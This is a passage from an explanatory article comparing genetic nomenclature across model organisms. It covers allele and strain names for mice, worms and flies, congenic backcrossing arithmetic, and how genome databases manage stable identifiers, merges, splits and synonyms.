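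The committee gives codes to producers, not to projects, because a code identifies the original source of an allele. In the KOMP project, several organisations worked to disable mouse genes one after another. If KOMP had its own code, a reader would not know which organisation had made a given allele, and the organisations would have had to share one series of numbers. In *Gstm3*[tm1(KOMP)Vlcg], the code Vlcg belongs to Velocigene, the part of the company Regeneron that made the allele. The project appears only in parentheses, and only projects that produce more than 1,000 alleles may add such a label. Authors can leave it out after the first full mention if the shorter symbol is still unique.

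### Derivatives and repairs

Some mouse alleles are designed to be altered later. *Tfam*[tm1Lrsn] contains short sequences called loxP, and the enzyme Cre removes the DNA between two of them. Mating mice that carry this allele with mice that make Cre can produce offspring with a shortened, heritable version of *Tfam*. This new allele is named *Tfam*[tm1.1Lrsn], where .1 marks the first derivative of tm1. If Cre acts only in certain tissues, the offspring can't pass the change on, and the committee doesn't name it.

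Worm geneticists follow a different rule for the same operation, giving each altered allele the next free number. In WormBase's example, researchers use Cre to cut a marker gene out of an engineered allele, *bus-50(e5002)*, and the result is *bus-50(e5003)*. Nothing in *e5003* shows that it came from *e5002*. For transgenes, worm geneticists can record descent. If someone alters *eIs2002*, the new transgene might be named *ozIs909[unc-119::mCherry \*eIs2002]*, where the asterisk marks the parent. WormBase suggests this so that a search for *eIs2002* will find everything made from it.

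The committee says that a derivative allele keeps its parent's designation and adds a decimal point and a number, so a mouse geneticist who reads tm1.1 can see that its parent is tm1. But all derivatives of one parent share a series of numbers. Read literally, the rule would let two laboratories that each bred a derivative from *Tfam*[tm1Lrsn] both name it tm1.1Lrsn. The committee also asks researchers to submit every mutant allele to the mouse or rat database, where a curator could catch the clash. Worm laboratories don't depend on a curator for this, because each takes the next number from its own series.

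Mouse allele names also record repairs. In *Crb1*[rd8+em1Mvw], rd8 is an old mutation of the gene *Crb1*, the plus sign means the gene is back to its normal form, and em1Mvw shows that Michael Wiles's laboratory restored it with a cutting enzyme. A repaired gene may not match the original everywhere, and readers might not know to check if the committee had treated it as wild type and written only a plus sign.

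### Naming the event and not the change

The name tm1Unc records that one laboratory altered one gene on one occasion. It doesn't describe the altered DNA. The mouse committee rejected names that do, since alleles with the same edit may differ elsewhere in the gene, and each laboratory looks hardest at the stretch it meant to alter. If two such alleles share a name and a difference turns up later, nobody can tell from the papers which animals had which allele. With separate names, a curator only has to link the two records if the alleles turn out to be identical. WormBase likewise advises a new name when researchers engineer a mutation that already exists in another worm.

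Perry and Smith (2021) add a practical objection in *Murine allele and transgene symbols*. One gene can produce several versions of its protein, some longer than others, so the same amino acid may have a different position in each. Their example is *Tyk2*[E775K], which means that the glutamic acid (E) at position 775 has become a lysine (K). The numbering has changed since the allele was named. In the five protein-coding transcripts they list, the position is 802, 779, 675, 616 and 779. None of these is 775, so a reader who relied on the name would look in the wrong place.

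The mouse committee permits standard sequence notation for describing a change, but not for naming the allele. Worm geneticists can add the description in brackets after the allele name, as in *bus-50(e5000[T110E])*. This seems better for readers because they can see the change alongside the name. If the position turns out to be wrong, an author can correct the bracket without changing *e5000*.

An allele name that records how a mutation was made may not show what the mutation is. Nobody can see from tm1 and em1 that two alleles have the same change, so a researcher who wants every mouse with that change has to search a database. The mouse committee does allow some names to describe the change. An author who replaces a gene with another may put the new gene in parentheses, as in *En1*[tm1(Otx2)Wrst], where *Otx2* replaces the coding region of *En1*. For natural variants of a single DNA letter,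 the allele's name can be a catalogue number and the letter, as in *Bag3*[rs31544129-G]. Researchers discover these variants in existing mice, so there may be no maker to name. The older practice of naming alleles after amino-acid changes also persists. Perry and Smith advise against it, yet one of the examples in their table is *Aqp2*[F204V].

### Flies: short superscripts and no laboratory codes

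FlyBase asks for allele symbols of no more than three characters where possible, and for consecutive numbers. The name *D*[4] identifies an allele of the gene *D* but doesn't show who made it or how. Two laboratories working on the same gene take numbers from the same series, so both could publish the same one. The names are easy to write, but someone has to sort out any duplicates afterwards.

Certain letters have fixed meanings. The letters rv mark a revertant, so *D*[4rv32] is the 32nd revertant of *D*[4]. An *n* marks an allele that makes none of the gene's protein, as in *Adh*[n1]. FlyBase does not accept a superscript taken from another mutation that the fly happened to carry when the allele arose, because readers would assume the two were related.

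Fly geneticists used to leave the number off the first allele and write *sc* for *sc*[1]. FlyBase now discourages this because it has caused considerable ambiguity. A bare *sc* could mean the gene, its first allele or a mutant that the author had not identified.

FlyBase uses an asterisk for an unidentified mutant allele, as in *w*[\*] for the gene *white*. The name isn't unique, since flies in two papers can both be *w*[\*] and have different mutations. But it lets an author admit to not knowing which allele a fly has, rather than guess a number or leave one out. Worm geneticists more often face the reverse problem, as with *lin(e1413)*, where they know the mutation but not the gene. The asterisk is a poor choice for readers who work across species, because it marks the parent in a worm transgene and a mutant inserted gene in a mouse transgene.

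When the makers of an engineered construct leave it unnamed, FlyBase gives it a symbol that includes the initial of the first author's surname, taken from the paper that first reported the allele. This is the closest FlyBase comes to a laboratory code. One letter gives the author very little credit, and readers still need the paper to identify the source.

### What happened when CRISPR arrived

CRISPR and related cutting methods gave every community the same new naming problem within a few years. Researchers had used them in more than forty species by 2017. Cutting a single target site can produce many alleles, from the loss of one DNA letter to the loss of 65,000, so a name based on the target would cover dozens of different mutations. Communities could already tell these alleles apart by serial number, but *Naming CRISPR alleles* (Knowlton and Smith, 2017) found that they disagreed on whether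 a name should also show that a mutation came from CRISPR.

| Species | Example of a CRISPR-type allele | Where the method appears |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | *Apoc2*[em1Arem] | Name and database record |
| Rat | *Mecp2*[em1Sage] | Name and database record |
| Frog | *Xtr.gsc*[em1Cho] | Name |
| Worm | *ect-2(xs110)* | Database record |
| Fly | *e*[HDR-CRISPR] | Database record; in the name if the author wishes |
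| Zebrafish | *kif5ba*[ae11] | Database record |
| Thale cress | *idm3-4* | Database record |
| Maize | *ms10-CRISPR1* | Database record; in the name if the author wishes |

A reader who sees *Apoc2*[em1Arem] in a paper knows that someone cut the gene and the cell repaired it. This is useful to know because one of the cell's two ways of repairing a cut is prone to errors. The name also remains in print whatever happens to the database, which matters now that WormBase has stopped issuing releases.

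The letters *em* cover CRISPR and two older cutting methods, so a researcher who needs to know which one was used has to open the record. This breadth was probably wise, since the committee will not need new letters for each new enzyme. Large deletions made with these methods do not have *em* in their names. For example, *Del(5Kit-Nmu)2Staka* is a deletion on mouse chromosome 5 that runs from the gene *Kit* to the gene *Nmu*. Satoru Takahashi's laboratory made it with a cutting enzyme, but its name follows the rules for rearranged chromosomes. The committee writes in its guidelines that any CRISPR allele "is always an em", which can only be true of mutations confined to one gene or one cluster of related genes. A search of mouse names for *em* would miss this deletion, so curators of the mouse database tag both *em* alleles and deletions like this one as endonuclease-mediated.

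Worm geneticists can name a CRISPR allele under their existing rules. The allele's database record can include the exact technique, and a curator can correct an error there without renaming the allele. But readers have to know where to look. In 2017 a worm researcher had to open a particular display on the allele's page or write a query in the database's own search language to find the technique. Other databases kept it in a field called "mutagen", so a search across species had to allow for both arrangements.

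The rules for flies and maize let authors put the method in an allele's name but don't require it, so a reader can't infer anything from its absence. In the fly symbol *e*[HDR-CRISPR], for an allele of the gene *ebony*, the part in brackets is ten characters long, though FlyBase prefers three. HDR is a common DNA repair process, so a second laboratory that edited *ebony* in the same way would have good reason to choose the same symbol.

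Knowlton and Smith conclude that researchers can find CRISPR alleles under either approach. They compared rules and did not measure how often searches fail or authors make mistakes, and both work for the mouse database. The mouse case still suggests that a community cannot do without the record, because mouse curators put the method in the name and had to tag it in the record as well. The maker's code is harder to move out of the name. If a laboratory numbered all its alleles of a gene in one series, *Apoc2*[em1Arem] would still be unique without the *em*, but without *Arem* it would have the same name as any other laboratory's first CRISPR allele of *Apoc2*.

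## How strain names record genetic background and descent

An allele name such as *e102* or *Cftr*[tm1Unc] identifies one mutation in one gene. An animal that carries the mutation has around twenty thousand other genes, which geneticists call its genetic background. Some of these genes can change the result of an experiment. Worm geneticists name a strain with only a laboratory code and a number, such as CB1833, and record its genotype elsewhere. Mouse geneticists try to fit the background, the source of the mutation and the mutation itself into the name, as in B6.129P2-*B2m*[tm1Unc]/Dcr.

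### Worms: a number that leads to a record

Brenner constructed the strain CB1833 in Cambridge. WormBase gives its genotype as *dpy-5(e61) unc-13(e51)*, which cannot be inferred from the name. The Caenorhabditis Genetics Center's *Variation Information* page for the allele *e1342* lists two strains that carry it. CB1472 has only this mutation, and CB2216 also has *dpy-5(e61)*. The names alone do not show that the two strains share a mutation.

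Worm geneticists can keep genotypes short because they share one reference background. A genotype lists every known difference from the wild-type strain, Bristol N2, and readers assume everything else is normal. If someone crosses part of a wild strain's chromosome into N2, the genotype lists that too. WormBase's example is *qqIR1(X, CB4856>N2)*, a region of the X chromosome from the Hawaiian strain CB4856 on an N2 background.

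An opaque name also survives changes in what people know about the strain. According to the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center's *Strain Information*, strain CB3533 carries *e1913*, an allele of *twk-18*, formerly *unc-110*. The stock centre had to correct the genotype but not the strain name. The same record also includes the practical information that two copies of the mutation kill a worm and that whoever keeps the stock should pick the uncoordinated worms in each generation.

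The strain is also listed as "outcrossed x2", which means it was crossed twice with normal worms. Chemicals that cause mutations usually cause several at once, and researchers outcross a new mutant to remove the ones they don't want. For this reason, the Loer lab says the strain number is the safest label for a tube of worms. The strain CB1490 carries the allele *e1490* and has been outcrossed. The original *e1490* mutant would appear to have the same genotype, but it still had the extra mutations.

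The record covers only known differences, though. Paul Sternberg, in *Strain data update from CGC*, points out that worm strains diverged over hundreds of generations and that researchers usually don't know a strain's full genotype. Even whole-genome sequencing would not settle it, because changes in gene copy number are often hard to detect. He asked editors and reviewers to insist on strain names in papers, so that researchers can sort out background effects that come to light later. This is probably the best argument for an opaque name, which identifies the animals even when nobody yet knows how they differ.

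A worm strain keeps its number when another laboratory starts its own colony, so two colonies can have the same number even after they diverge genetically. WormBase recommends keeping strains frozen to prevent this divergence.

### Inbred mice and the chain of keepers

Mouse breeders can't rely on a single reference background, because they use many inbred strains. Under the *Guidelines for Nomenclature of Mouse and Rat Strains* (International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice, 2024), a strain is inbred if it has been bred by brother-sister mating for at least 20 consecutive generations and all its members descend from a single pair at generation 20 or later. By then, an animal's two copies of the genome differ at only about 1 per cent of places. The strain gets a short symbol in capitals, or capitals and numbers, such as A or C3H. Strains that share an origin but separated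 before generation 20 get similar symbols, such as NZB, NZC and NZO.

A slash and a laboratory code identify a substrain. For example, A/He is Walter Heston's substrain of strain A. If a substrain moves to a new keeper, the new code follows the old one without another slash, so C3H/HeH is the colony that Harwell, a British research centre, derived from Heston's C3H. Each code starts with a capital letter, so readers can tell where one ends and the next begins. A laboratory with several substrains numbers them, as in FL/1Re and FL/2Re. Some older names, such as DBA/1 and DBA/2, break this pattern because they refer to separate strains.

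The Rat Genome Database's *Condensed Strain Nomenclature Guidelines* count a branch as a substrain if breeders separated it between generations 20 and 40 of inbreeding, when the strain still had some variation to divide, if the branches have been apart for 20 generations or more, or if someone has found a genetic difference between them. The guidelines allow up to three codes for a strain's keepers, as in BN/NHsdMcwi, but don't explain what to do about a fourth.

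The committee has strain names accumulate codes because genetic differences accumulate too. New mutations arise in every colony, and in a line of brother-sister matings one of them can spread by chance to every animal. How fast this happens depends partly on how carefully each facility checks its mice.

Neuroscientists found one such mutation by accident. In *Deletion of the alpha-synuclein locus in a subpopulation of C57BL/6J inbred mice*, Specht and Schoepfer (2001) compared gene activity in genetically altered mice and saw a striking difference in only one gene, the one for alpha-synuclein, a protein involved in several brain diseases. The cause was a deletion carried by some C57BL/6J mice but not others. *Genetic quality assurance and genetic monitoring of laboratory mice and rats*, a working-group report, identifies the affected substrain as C57BL/6JOlaHsd and adds that its mice also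 lack the gene for multimerin. In the name, J stands for the Jackson Laboratory, and Ola and Hsd stand for later keepers. An author who writes only C57BL/6J omits the part of the name that would alert a reader to the deletion.

*Deletion in chromosome 6 spanning alpha-synuclein and multimerin1 loci in the Rab27a/b double knockout mouse* (2022) reports another case of this problem, a deletion in the same region in mice that another group had bred in 2007 to lack two unrelated genes. This deletion was slightly smaller than the one published earlier, so it may not be the same deletion, though a shared ancestor seems the most likely explanation. The name "*Rab27a/b* double knockout" gives the genes that the breeders meant to disable but not the genetic background. For fifteen years, anyone who compared these mice with ordinary ones could have mistaken an effect of missing alpha-synuclein for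 an effect of losing the *Rab27* genes.

Other researchers now buy the Hsd substrain on purpose, as a ready-made alpha-synuclein knockout. *Characterization of pSer129-αSyn Pathology and Neurofilament Light-Chain Release* (2024) describes one such use and gives the substrain's name as C57BL/6OlaHsd, without the J.

The two most common substrains of C57BL/6, C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N, separated in 1951. J mice lack part of the gene *Nnt*, and N mice have the *Crb1* mutation rd8, which damages the retina. *Show and tell*, an article on what pathologists should disclose, therefore calls "C57BL/6" on its own inadequate. An eye researcher who unknowingly used N mice might blame a drug for damage the mice already had.

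A chain of codes can also be incomplete. According to Mouse Genome Informatics, all C57BL/6 substrains derive from C57BL/6J, so under the accumulation rule C57BL/6N should be named C57BL/6JN. A reader who trusts the existing name would take J and N for two independent branches. A code also doesn't show whether or how a colony has changed. The committee asks suppliers to state how many generations a strain has been separated from its parent, and buyers have to look for this in the supplier's information.

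### One mutation on an unchanged background

A mutant strain is simplest to name when its mutation arose within an inbred strain. Geneticists call such a strain coisogenic, meaning it differs from its parent strain at only one place in the genome. Its name is the parent strain's name, followed by a hyphen and the allele's symbol.

The committee gives the example of 129S7/SvEvBrd-*Fyn*[tm1Sor]. To make this strain, researchers altered the gene *Fyn* in embryonic stem cells from 129S7/SvEvBrd. They produced mice with a mix of altered and normal cells, then mated those mice with 129S7/SvEvBrd mice. They used no other strain, so a comparison with normal 129S7/SvEvBrd mice should show the effect of altering *Fyn* alone. The committee still warns of possible mutations elsewhere in the genome, and of genetic drift if breeders don't cross the mutants back to the parent strain from time to time.

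Under the present mouse rules, a strain's name does not show whether a mouse has one copy of the mutation or two, so a reader has to look it up, as a worm geneticist would. Two copies of the mutation in C57BL/6J-*Aqp2*[cph] generally kill mice while they are young, so breeders maintain the strain by mating mice that have one. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Coisogenics, Congenics, and Other Specialized Strains*, a chapter of a 1995 textbook, uses an older convention that shows the number of copies. It writes B6-*T*/+ for a strain that breeders maintain with one mutant copy of *T*.

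### How much donor DNA is left after backcrossing

Researchers often want to study a mutation from one strain in another. They mate a mouse that has the mutation (the donor) with the inbred strain they want (the host). They then mate the offspring that inherited the mutation with the host strain again, and repeat. The result is a congenic strain, which ideally differs from the host only around the selected gene.

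In B6.129P2-*B2m*[tm1Unc]/Dcr, the host strain comes before the full stop and the donor strain after it. B6 is short for C57BL/6J and 129P2 for 129P2/OlaHsd. Dcr is the code of Derry Roopenian's laboratory, which did the backcrossing. B6 can also mean a C57BL/6 mouse of unidentified substrain, so the abbreviation is less precise than the full substrain name.

The offspring of the first cross get half their DNA from the donor. In each later cross, the host parent contributes no donor DNA, and the other parent passes on, on average, half of its donor DNA. The donor's share therefore halves every generation on chromosomes that don't carry the selected gene. If the first cross counts as generation 1, the share at generation N is (1/2)^N, which is 3.1 per cent at generation 5 and 0.1 per cent at generation 10.

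The 1995 textbook's formula, (1/2)^(N−1), gives the fraction of places in the genome where the mouse still has one donor copy and one host copy. This is twice the donor's share of the DNA, because only one of the two copies at each of those places comes from the donor.

A strain is fully congenic at generation 10, but since the late 1990s the committee has accepted congenic names from generation 5 if accompanying documents give the number of generations. The number is not part of the name, but breeders can add it in parentheses afterwards. For example, (N10F6) means ten generations of backcrossing followed by six of brother-sister mating. A strain with a full stop in its name may therefore carry up to 3.1 per cent unlinked donor DNA if the name is recent, but more likely carries 0.1 per cent or less if the name is older.

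DNA close to the selected gene is lost more slowly, because breeders keep only offspring that inherited the gene, and nearby DNA is usually inherited with it. The two are separated only if the paired chromosomes exchange segments at a point between them. Geneticists measure distance along a chromosome by how often this happens. Two points are one centimorgan (cM) apart if an exchange separates them in 1 per cent of offspring. A piece of donor DNA one centimorgan from the gene therefore has a 99 per cent chance of remaining after each backcross, and a 91 per cent chance of remaining after all nine backcrosses up to generation 10, compared with about 0.2 per cent for a piece on another chromosome.

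In a single generation, the nearest exchange on one side of the gene is on average 100 cM away. After N generations, the nearest exchange from any of them is about 100/N cM away, so the donor segment, counting both sides, is about 200/N cM long. The textbook's full formula, 200(1 − 2^−N)/N, gives nearly the same length after generation 5.

| Generation | Donor share of unlinked DNA | Average donor segment around the gene |
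|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 39 cM |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20 cM |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10 cM |
| 100 | effectively none | 2 cM |

The mouse genome is about 1,600 cM long, according to a figure that Mouse Genome Informatics describes as generally quoted but unsupported. A 20 cM segment is a little over 1 per cent of that, but a backcrossed mouse has it on only one chromosome of the pair, so it makes up about 0.6 per cent of the mouse's DNA. At generation 10, that is roughly six times as much as all the other donor DNA in the mouse. Further backcrossing does very little to remove the segment, and Peirce, in *Looking at Old Tools in New Ways*, doubts that anyone has ever removed the flanking genes entirely by simple backcrossing.

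Testing the offspring works better. In the textbook's example, a breeder tests fifty mice at generation 10 for donor DNA at markers one to five centimorgans from the gene. At least one mouse has very probably lost the donor DNA on one side of the gene. Testing its offspring for the other side can reduce the donor segment to five centimorgans or less by generation 11. Breeders can also use markers across the genome to pick the offspring with the least donor DNA in each generation, which produces the equivalent of ten generations of backcrossing in as few as five. The committee's limit for these "speed congenics" is 0.01 per cent of unlinked donor DNA. This is probably a slip for 0.01, or 1 per cent, the limit it gives for other congenics, because ordinary backcrossing would take 14 generations to reach 0.01 per cent.

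### A neighbour that took part in the experiment

Immunologists studying the enzyme caspase-1 had trouble with this kind of segment. Their mice, which lacked a working caspase-1 gene, were made from stem cells of a 129 strain that has a natural mutation in the gene for a related enzyme, caspase-11. *The Role of NLRP3 and IL-1β in the Pathogenesis of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* explains that the two genes are so close together that backcrossing does not easily separate them, so the "caspase-1-deficient" mice had neither enzyme. A later study of bowel inflammation used mice that lacked only caspase-1 and got a very different result from an earlier study of the double mutants.

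According to *The Use of CRISPR/Cas9 Gene Editing to Confirm Congenic Contaminations in Host-Pathogen Interaction Studies*, the discovery was made in 2011, when researchers had known about this kind of contamination for years but often ignored it. The paper cites an estimate that up to 80 per cent of the genetically modified mice in the mouse database came from 129 stem cells. The working-group report cites another estimate from the same research, that close to 1,000 protein-coding genes could be abnormally active or inactive in the 129 segments of these mice.

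A descriptive name is useful here. The 129P2 in B6.129P2-*B2m*[tm1Unc]/Dcr shows that the genes near *B2m* come from a 129 strain, so C57BL/6J alone is not a perfect control. The committee calls the donor symbol essential for telling congenic strains from coisogenic ones. In 1995 some names left it out, and readers had to check the original publication to find out which kind of strain they had.

But the name does not show how long the segment is or which genes are in it. Breeders who have mapped a transferred segment can put its two outermost markers in the name, as in B6.CBA-(D4Mit25-D4Mit80)/Lt, though donor DNA may extend beyond the markers they tested.

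### Mixed stocks and names that go out of date

Before backcross generation 5, mouse geneticists separate the abbreviations for the background strains with a semicolon instead of a full stop. B6;129P2-*Ackr4*[tm1Dgen]/Mmnc denotes a stock of mixed C57BL/6J and 129P2 background with a disabled *Ackr4* gene, bred at a stock centre with the code Mmnc. The mice in such a stock are not necessarily inbred and may differ from one another at many genes.

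Three of the committee's examples have the same *B2m* mutation and show how much history the punctuation can carry:

- B6;129P2-*B2m*[tm1Unc]/Unc is a mixed stock.
- B6.129P2-*B2m*[tm1Unc]/Dcr is congenic on C57BL/6J.
- C3.129P2(B6)-*B2m*[tm1Unc]/Dcr is congenic on a different host, C3H/HeJ. Its breeders took the mutation from the mixed stock, so (B6) warns of possible traces of C57BL/6J.

A geneticist can work out much of the mutation's history from these names. A less experienced reader may not notice that the first two differ by more than the final code, and if a typist replaces the semicolon with a full stop, the name will wrongly identify a mixed stock as a congenic strain.

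If more than two strains contributed, the name may begin with STOCK, as in STOCK *ey4*/BOC, and it then doesn't record the background. A STOCK line that is later inbred should get a proper strain name, but the change is optional, so some lines still labelled STOCK are inbred. Likewise, a B6;129P2 line repeatedly crossed to C57BL/6J qualifies at generation 5 for a full stop in place of the semicolon. A name that describes the animals has to be updated when they change, and papers published before the update will still have the old name.

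All these names depend on breeding records, which may be wrong or missing. The committee now lets genetic tests inform the name, particularly where they conflict with the recorded history. A laboratory can check whether its mice match their name with a test such as MiniMUGA, which examines a mouse's DNA at a fixed set of markers. *The updated mouse universal genotyping array bioinformatic pipeline improves genetic QC in laboratory mice* (2024) describes changes to the test's software that estimate how much each background contributed to a mouse and detect commercial substrains more reliably.

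### Where the description gives out

One of the committee's approved names is NOD.Cg-*Prkdc*[scid] *H2-K1*[tm1Bpe] *H2-Ab1*[em1Mvw] *H2-D1*[tm1Bpe] *Il2rg*[tm1Wjl]/Sz. It has 68 characters without the square brackets, compared with six for CB1833. NOD is the host strain, the five alleles are listed in the order of their positions on the chromosomes, and Sz stands for Leonard Shultz's laboratory. A paper that repeated the whole name would be hard to read, so the committee lets authors abbreviate it after giving it once in full, but each author may choose a different abbreviation.

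The name is long but contains little about descent. The strain's five alleles came from several donors, so the name has Cg, for complex genetic origin, in the donor's place. A name with Cg there may not list further donors in parentheses. Names describe descent most fully for strains with one donor and one mutation, whose history would be easy enough to look up.

The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice once allowed more detailed names for certain strains from KOMP and a similar project, EUCOMM. These strains came from three sublines of C57BL/6, and breeders wanted to record the uncommon ones. One such name is B6Brd;B6Dnk;B6N-*Tyr*[c-Brd] *Jph3*[tm1a(KOMP)Wtsi]/Mbp. The first abbreviation stands for the background of the original colony, the second for the strain used in a test cross, and the third for the source of the stem cells. If the first two were the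 same, the name had only two abbreviations. Readers had to know this order, which differs from that of other mixed stocks, and might still need a separate list to find out which strain had played which part. The committee no longer approves the form and explains it only so that people can read existing names. The sublines can matter, as the J and N mice show, but a database record with three labelled fields would hold the same information with less risk of misreading.

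Some mouse strains have names that are close to the worm design. BXD1 and BXD2 are inbred strains from a cross between C57BL/6 and DBA/2. The letters show the parents, and one database assigns the numbers for all laboratories. Another set, the Collaborative Cross, has eight founder strains. Eight abbreviations would make a name too long to use, so a name such as CC0058/Unc includes only the set, the strain number and the breeder.

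Repositories use opaque numbers alongside the descriptive names. IMSR's *Participate*, which instructs stock centres on contributing to an international mouse catalogue, includes a sample entry for the strain C57BL/6J-*Rag1*[tm1Mom] *Ins2*[Akita]/J, which also has the stock number 4369. The file lists the two mutations on separate lines, with fields for each gene's chromosome and each mutation's type, much like a worm strain's record. *Mouse Genome Database (MGD)* describes the database's new strain pages, which then covered more than 64,000 strains and gave each one's standard name, unique identifier, repository stock numbers and synonyms.

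## Database identifiers, synonyms and changes of name

The worm, fly and mouse databases give every gene an opaque code in addition to its unique official name, because official names change. FlyBase (2017) renames genes to follow its rules or researchers' preferences, and also when two symbols are easy to confuse. Earlier papers and spreadsheets still have the old symbol. FlyBase's *Genetic nomenclature for Drosophila melanogaster* forbids giving a discarded symbol to a new gene, which helps to keep readers of old papers from looking up the wrong one. Software also needs to follow a gene through changes of name, and it can do this with the code, which stays the same.

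### The worm identifiers of 2004

Keith Bradnam, who writes ACGT, joined WormBase in 2001. In April 2026 he published an account of how he came to design a new identifier for every worm gene.

Worm genes already had sequence names such as T10A3.1, but these describe a gene's position, and later discoveries had put the numbers out of order. The names also refer to stretches of cloned DNA that overlapped, so software could predict the same gene on two neighbouring stretches and give it two unrelated names.

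Many predictions were wrong in other ways. Two neighbouring genes might turn out to be parts of a single gene that can produce several versions of its protein. In Bradnam's invented example, C55B6.4 and C55B6.5 become C55B6.4a and C55B6.4b. He recalls that the choice of which number to keep was somewhat arbitrary. A reader who had noted C55B6.5 would no longer find a gene under that name, while one who had noted C55B6.4 would find a larger gene than the one in the old paper, a change that is harder to notice.

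Bradnam chose the prefix WBGene followed by eight digits, so *unc-10* also has the identifier WBGene00006750. He borrowed the format from Ensembl, a genome database whose gene codes look like ENSG00000139618. Leading zeros give every code the same length, which makes the codes easier for software to handle. For instance, programs often sort text character by character, and would put gene 10 before gene 9 without the zeros. A fixed length also makes a missing digit easy to detect. But the codes have no check digit, as ISBNs do, to catch errors such as two swapped digits, so a miscopied code may well belong to another real gene.

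Eight digits allow for 99,999,999 genes. This seemed like overkill when *C. elegans* had about 20,000, but Bradnam worried that five digits might run out. They would have, because the highest number he could find in WormBase's last release was WBGene00311061, a gene of the roundworm *Pristionchus pacificus*. Six digits would have been enough so far, but the two spare digits have almost no downside, and lengthening the codes later could have broken any program that expected a fixed length.

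WormBase introduced the identifiers in 2004, along with a better way of recording when genes appear, disappear, merge or split. These records matter as much as the identifiers, because a gene can turn out to be two genes or half of one, even though its opaque code can't become inaccurate.

### The fly and mouse forms

A fly identifier consists of FB, two letters for the type of record, and usually seven digits. FlyBase's *Overview* gives FBgn0284084 for the gene *wingless*, FBal0018482 for its allele *wg*[1] and FBsn0000276 for the wild-type strain Oregon-R. FlyBase has more than twenty types of record, including images and published references.

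The mouse database uses the prefix MGI: and a number for nearly everything. The gene *Kit* is MGI:96677. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Querying by Accession ID* lists MGI:1856798 as an allele and MGI:3028467 as the strain C57BL/6J. A reader can't tell from these codes which is the gene, which is the allele and which is the strain. Fly database codes show the type of record, so an allele's code in a column of genes is easy to spot.

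The fly form is better for catching mistakes, and its two letters are fairly safe because a gene rarely turns out to be an image or a strain. Encoding finer distinctions is riskier. If a gene with a CG placeholder turns out not to encode a protein, curators have to change the CG to CR, and FlyBase's *Changes affecting gene model number or type in release 4.2* (2005) includes a standard comment for this. The FBgn identifier can stay the same because its prefix covers both kinds of gene.

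A code also needs to show who issued it. Mouse Genome Informatics lists 10094A-C10 both as an old name for the gene *Vmn1r37* and as the code of a cell line from the company Regeneron. Neither use has a prefix, so a search for the code may return the wrong item. The Alliance of Genome Resources, which combines data from several species' databases, adds another prefix to the worm codes, as in WB:WBGene00006750. A database that receives codes from many sources can't rely on every source having chosen a distinctive format, so the extra prefix is useful even though it looks redundant for worms.

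### What happens in a merge or a split

Each FlyBase record has one current, primary identifier and may also have secondary identifiers, which generally come from records that curators have merged or split. FlyBase's *Identifiers* describes what happens in each case. A gene model, in the last row of this table, is FlyBase's description of where a gene lies in the DNA and what it produces.

| Event | Primary identifier afterwards | Old identifier | What a reader of an old paper finds |
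|---|---|---|---|
| Curators rename a gene | The same | Still current | The same record under a new symbol |
| Two records turn out to be one gene | A new one | Both become secondary identifiers of the merged record | One record with the data from both |
| One record turns out to cover two genes | A new one for each gene | Becomes a secondary identifier of both records | Two records to choose between |
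| Curators withdraw a gene model | The same | Still current | The published data, but no current gene model |

The gene *wingless* has a merged record. Fly geneticists described *Glazed* flies with small, smooth eyes, *Sternopleural* flies with extra bristles, *spade* flies with short, broad wings, and *wingless* flies with one or both wings missing. FlyBase's *Gene* (2026) treats all four as mutants of one gene, which has the primary identifier FBgn0284084 and six secondary identifiers.

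Someone with an old paper about *Glazed* can search for its symbol, *Gla*, and find the *wingless* record, which lists *Gla* as a synonym. Any of the six old identifiers should lead there too. But the record draws on 3,605 references, and much of what they report about *wingless* won't concern flies with small eyes. The list of secondary identifiers also doesn't show which mutant each number used to identify. To find the right flies, the reader has to go from the gene to its alleles.

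For this reason, under the fly rules, curators keep the discarded gene's symbol in the allele superscript. The allele *spd*[fg] of *spade* becomes *wg*[spd-fg], much as the mouse allele *Kit*[W-v] keeps the W of dominant spotting. If the discarded gene had only one mutant allele, numbered 1, curators drop the number and use the old gene symbol alone as the superscript.

When FlyBase merges two genes, it issues a new identifier rather than keeping one of the old ones, so an old identifier always refers to the gene as curators understood it at the time. When it splits a gene record, it gives both genes new identifiers, even if the record was originally about one of them. The disadvantage is that people who treat these identifiers as permanent will find that some are out of date.

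FlyBase's *ID Validator* converts lists of old identifiers and symbols to current ones where possible. A related function in FlyBase's software labels each gene identifier as current, updated or split. Software can replace an updated identifier automatically. After a split, somebody has to work out which of the new genes was meant in the paper that used the old identifier, perhaps from a DNA sequence or a position on the chromosome. If the paper gives neither, it may be impossible to identify the gene.

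Mergers and splits were common when the fly genome sequence was new. The *Release 3 Notes* (2004) count 707 mergers and 676 splits between Release 2 and Release 3.1, in a genome with about 13,500 known protein-coding genes. A small group of curators had checked the predictions by hand against a large amount of new evidence. The next update had 37 mergers and 26 splits. By June 2026 the gene models were much more stable, and FlyBase (2026) reports no mergers or splits in annotation release 6.68. A new naming scheme will probably need most of its corrections early, when people know least about what they are naming.

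### Identifiers that led nowhere

The first two releases of the fly genome also gave each transcript, the RNA copy of a gene, an identifier consisting of CT and a number. Release 3 replaced these with the gene's identifier and a suffix, as in CG12345-RA and CG12345-RB. There is no mapping from the CT identifiers to the new ones.

A reader who finds a CT number in a paper from 2001 can search FlyBase for it and will usually reach a gene, because most CT numbers became synonyms of genes. But if the gene has several transcripts, the reader can't tell which one the paper refers to. If the original gene has since been divided, or its parts redistributed, the number may no longer correspond to a single gene. The CT identifiers were opaque, but that didn't prevent these problems because nobody had recorded what replaced them.

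FlyBase has also retired a whole class of its own identifiers, FBan, which it once used for annotations.

### Finding a gene by an old name

Synonyms mainly help readers who have a gene's name but not its identifier. Some are former official names, such as *M(3)95A* for the ribosomal gene now called *RpS3*. Others are systematic names that curators added without making them official. For example, the gene *string of pearls* (*sop*) encodes the ribosomal protein S2, so its systematic name would be *RpS2*. The gene kept its mutant name, and curators added *RpS2* as a synonym, so a search for either name finds the gene.

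Misreadings can also become synonyms. FlyBase's *Allele* (2026) describes the allele *wg*[l-17], whose superscript begins with a lowercase L. The allele's other names include *wg*[1-17], with the digit one, and *wg*[I-17], with a capital I. The three names look almost identical in many typefaces, and a search for one may miss the others. The identifier FBal0018509 leads to the same record whichever character an author typed.

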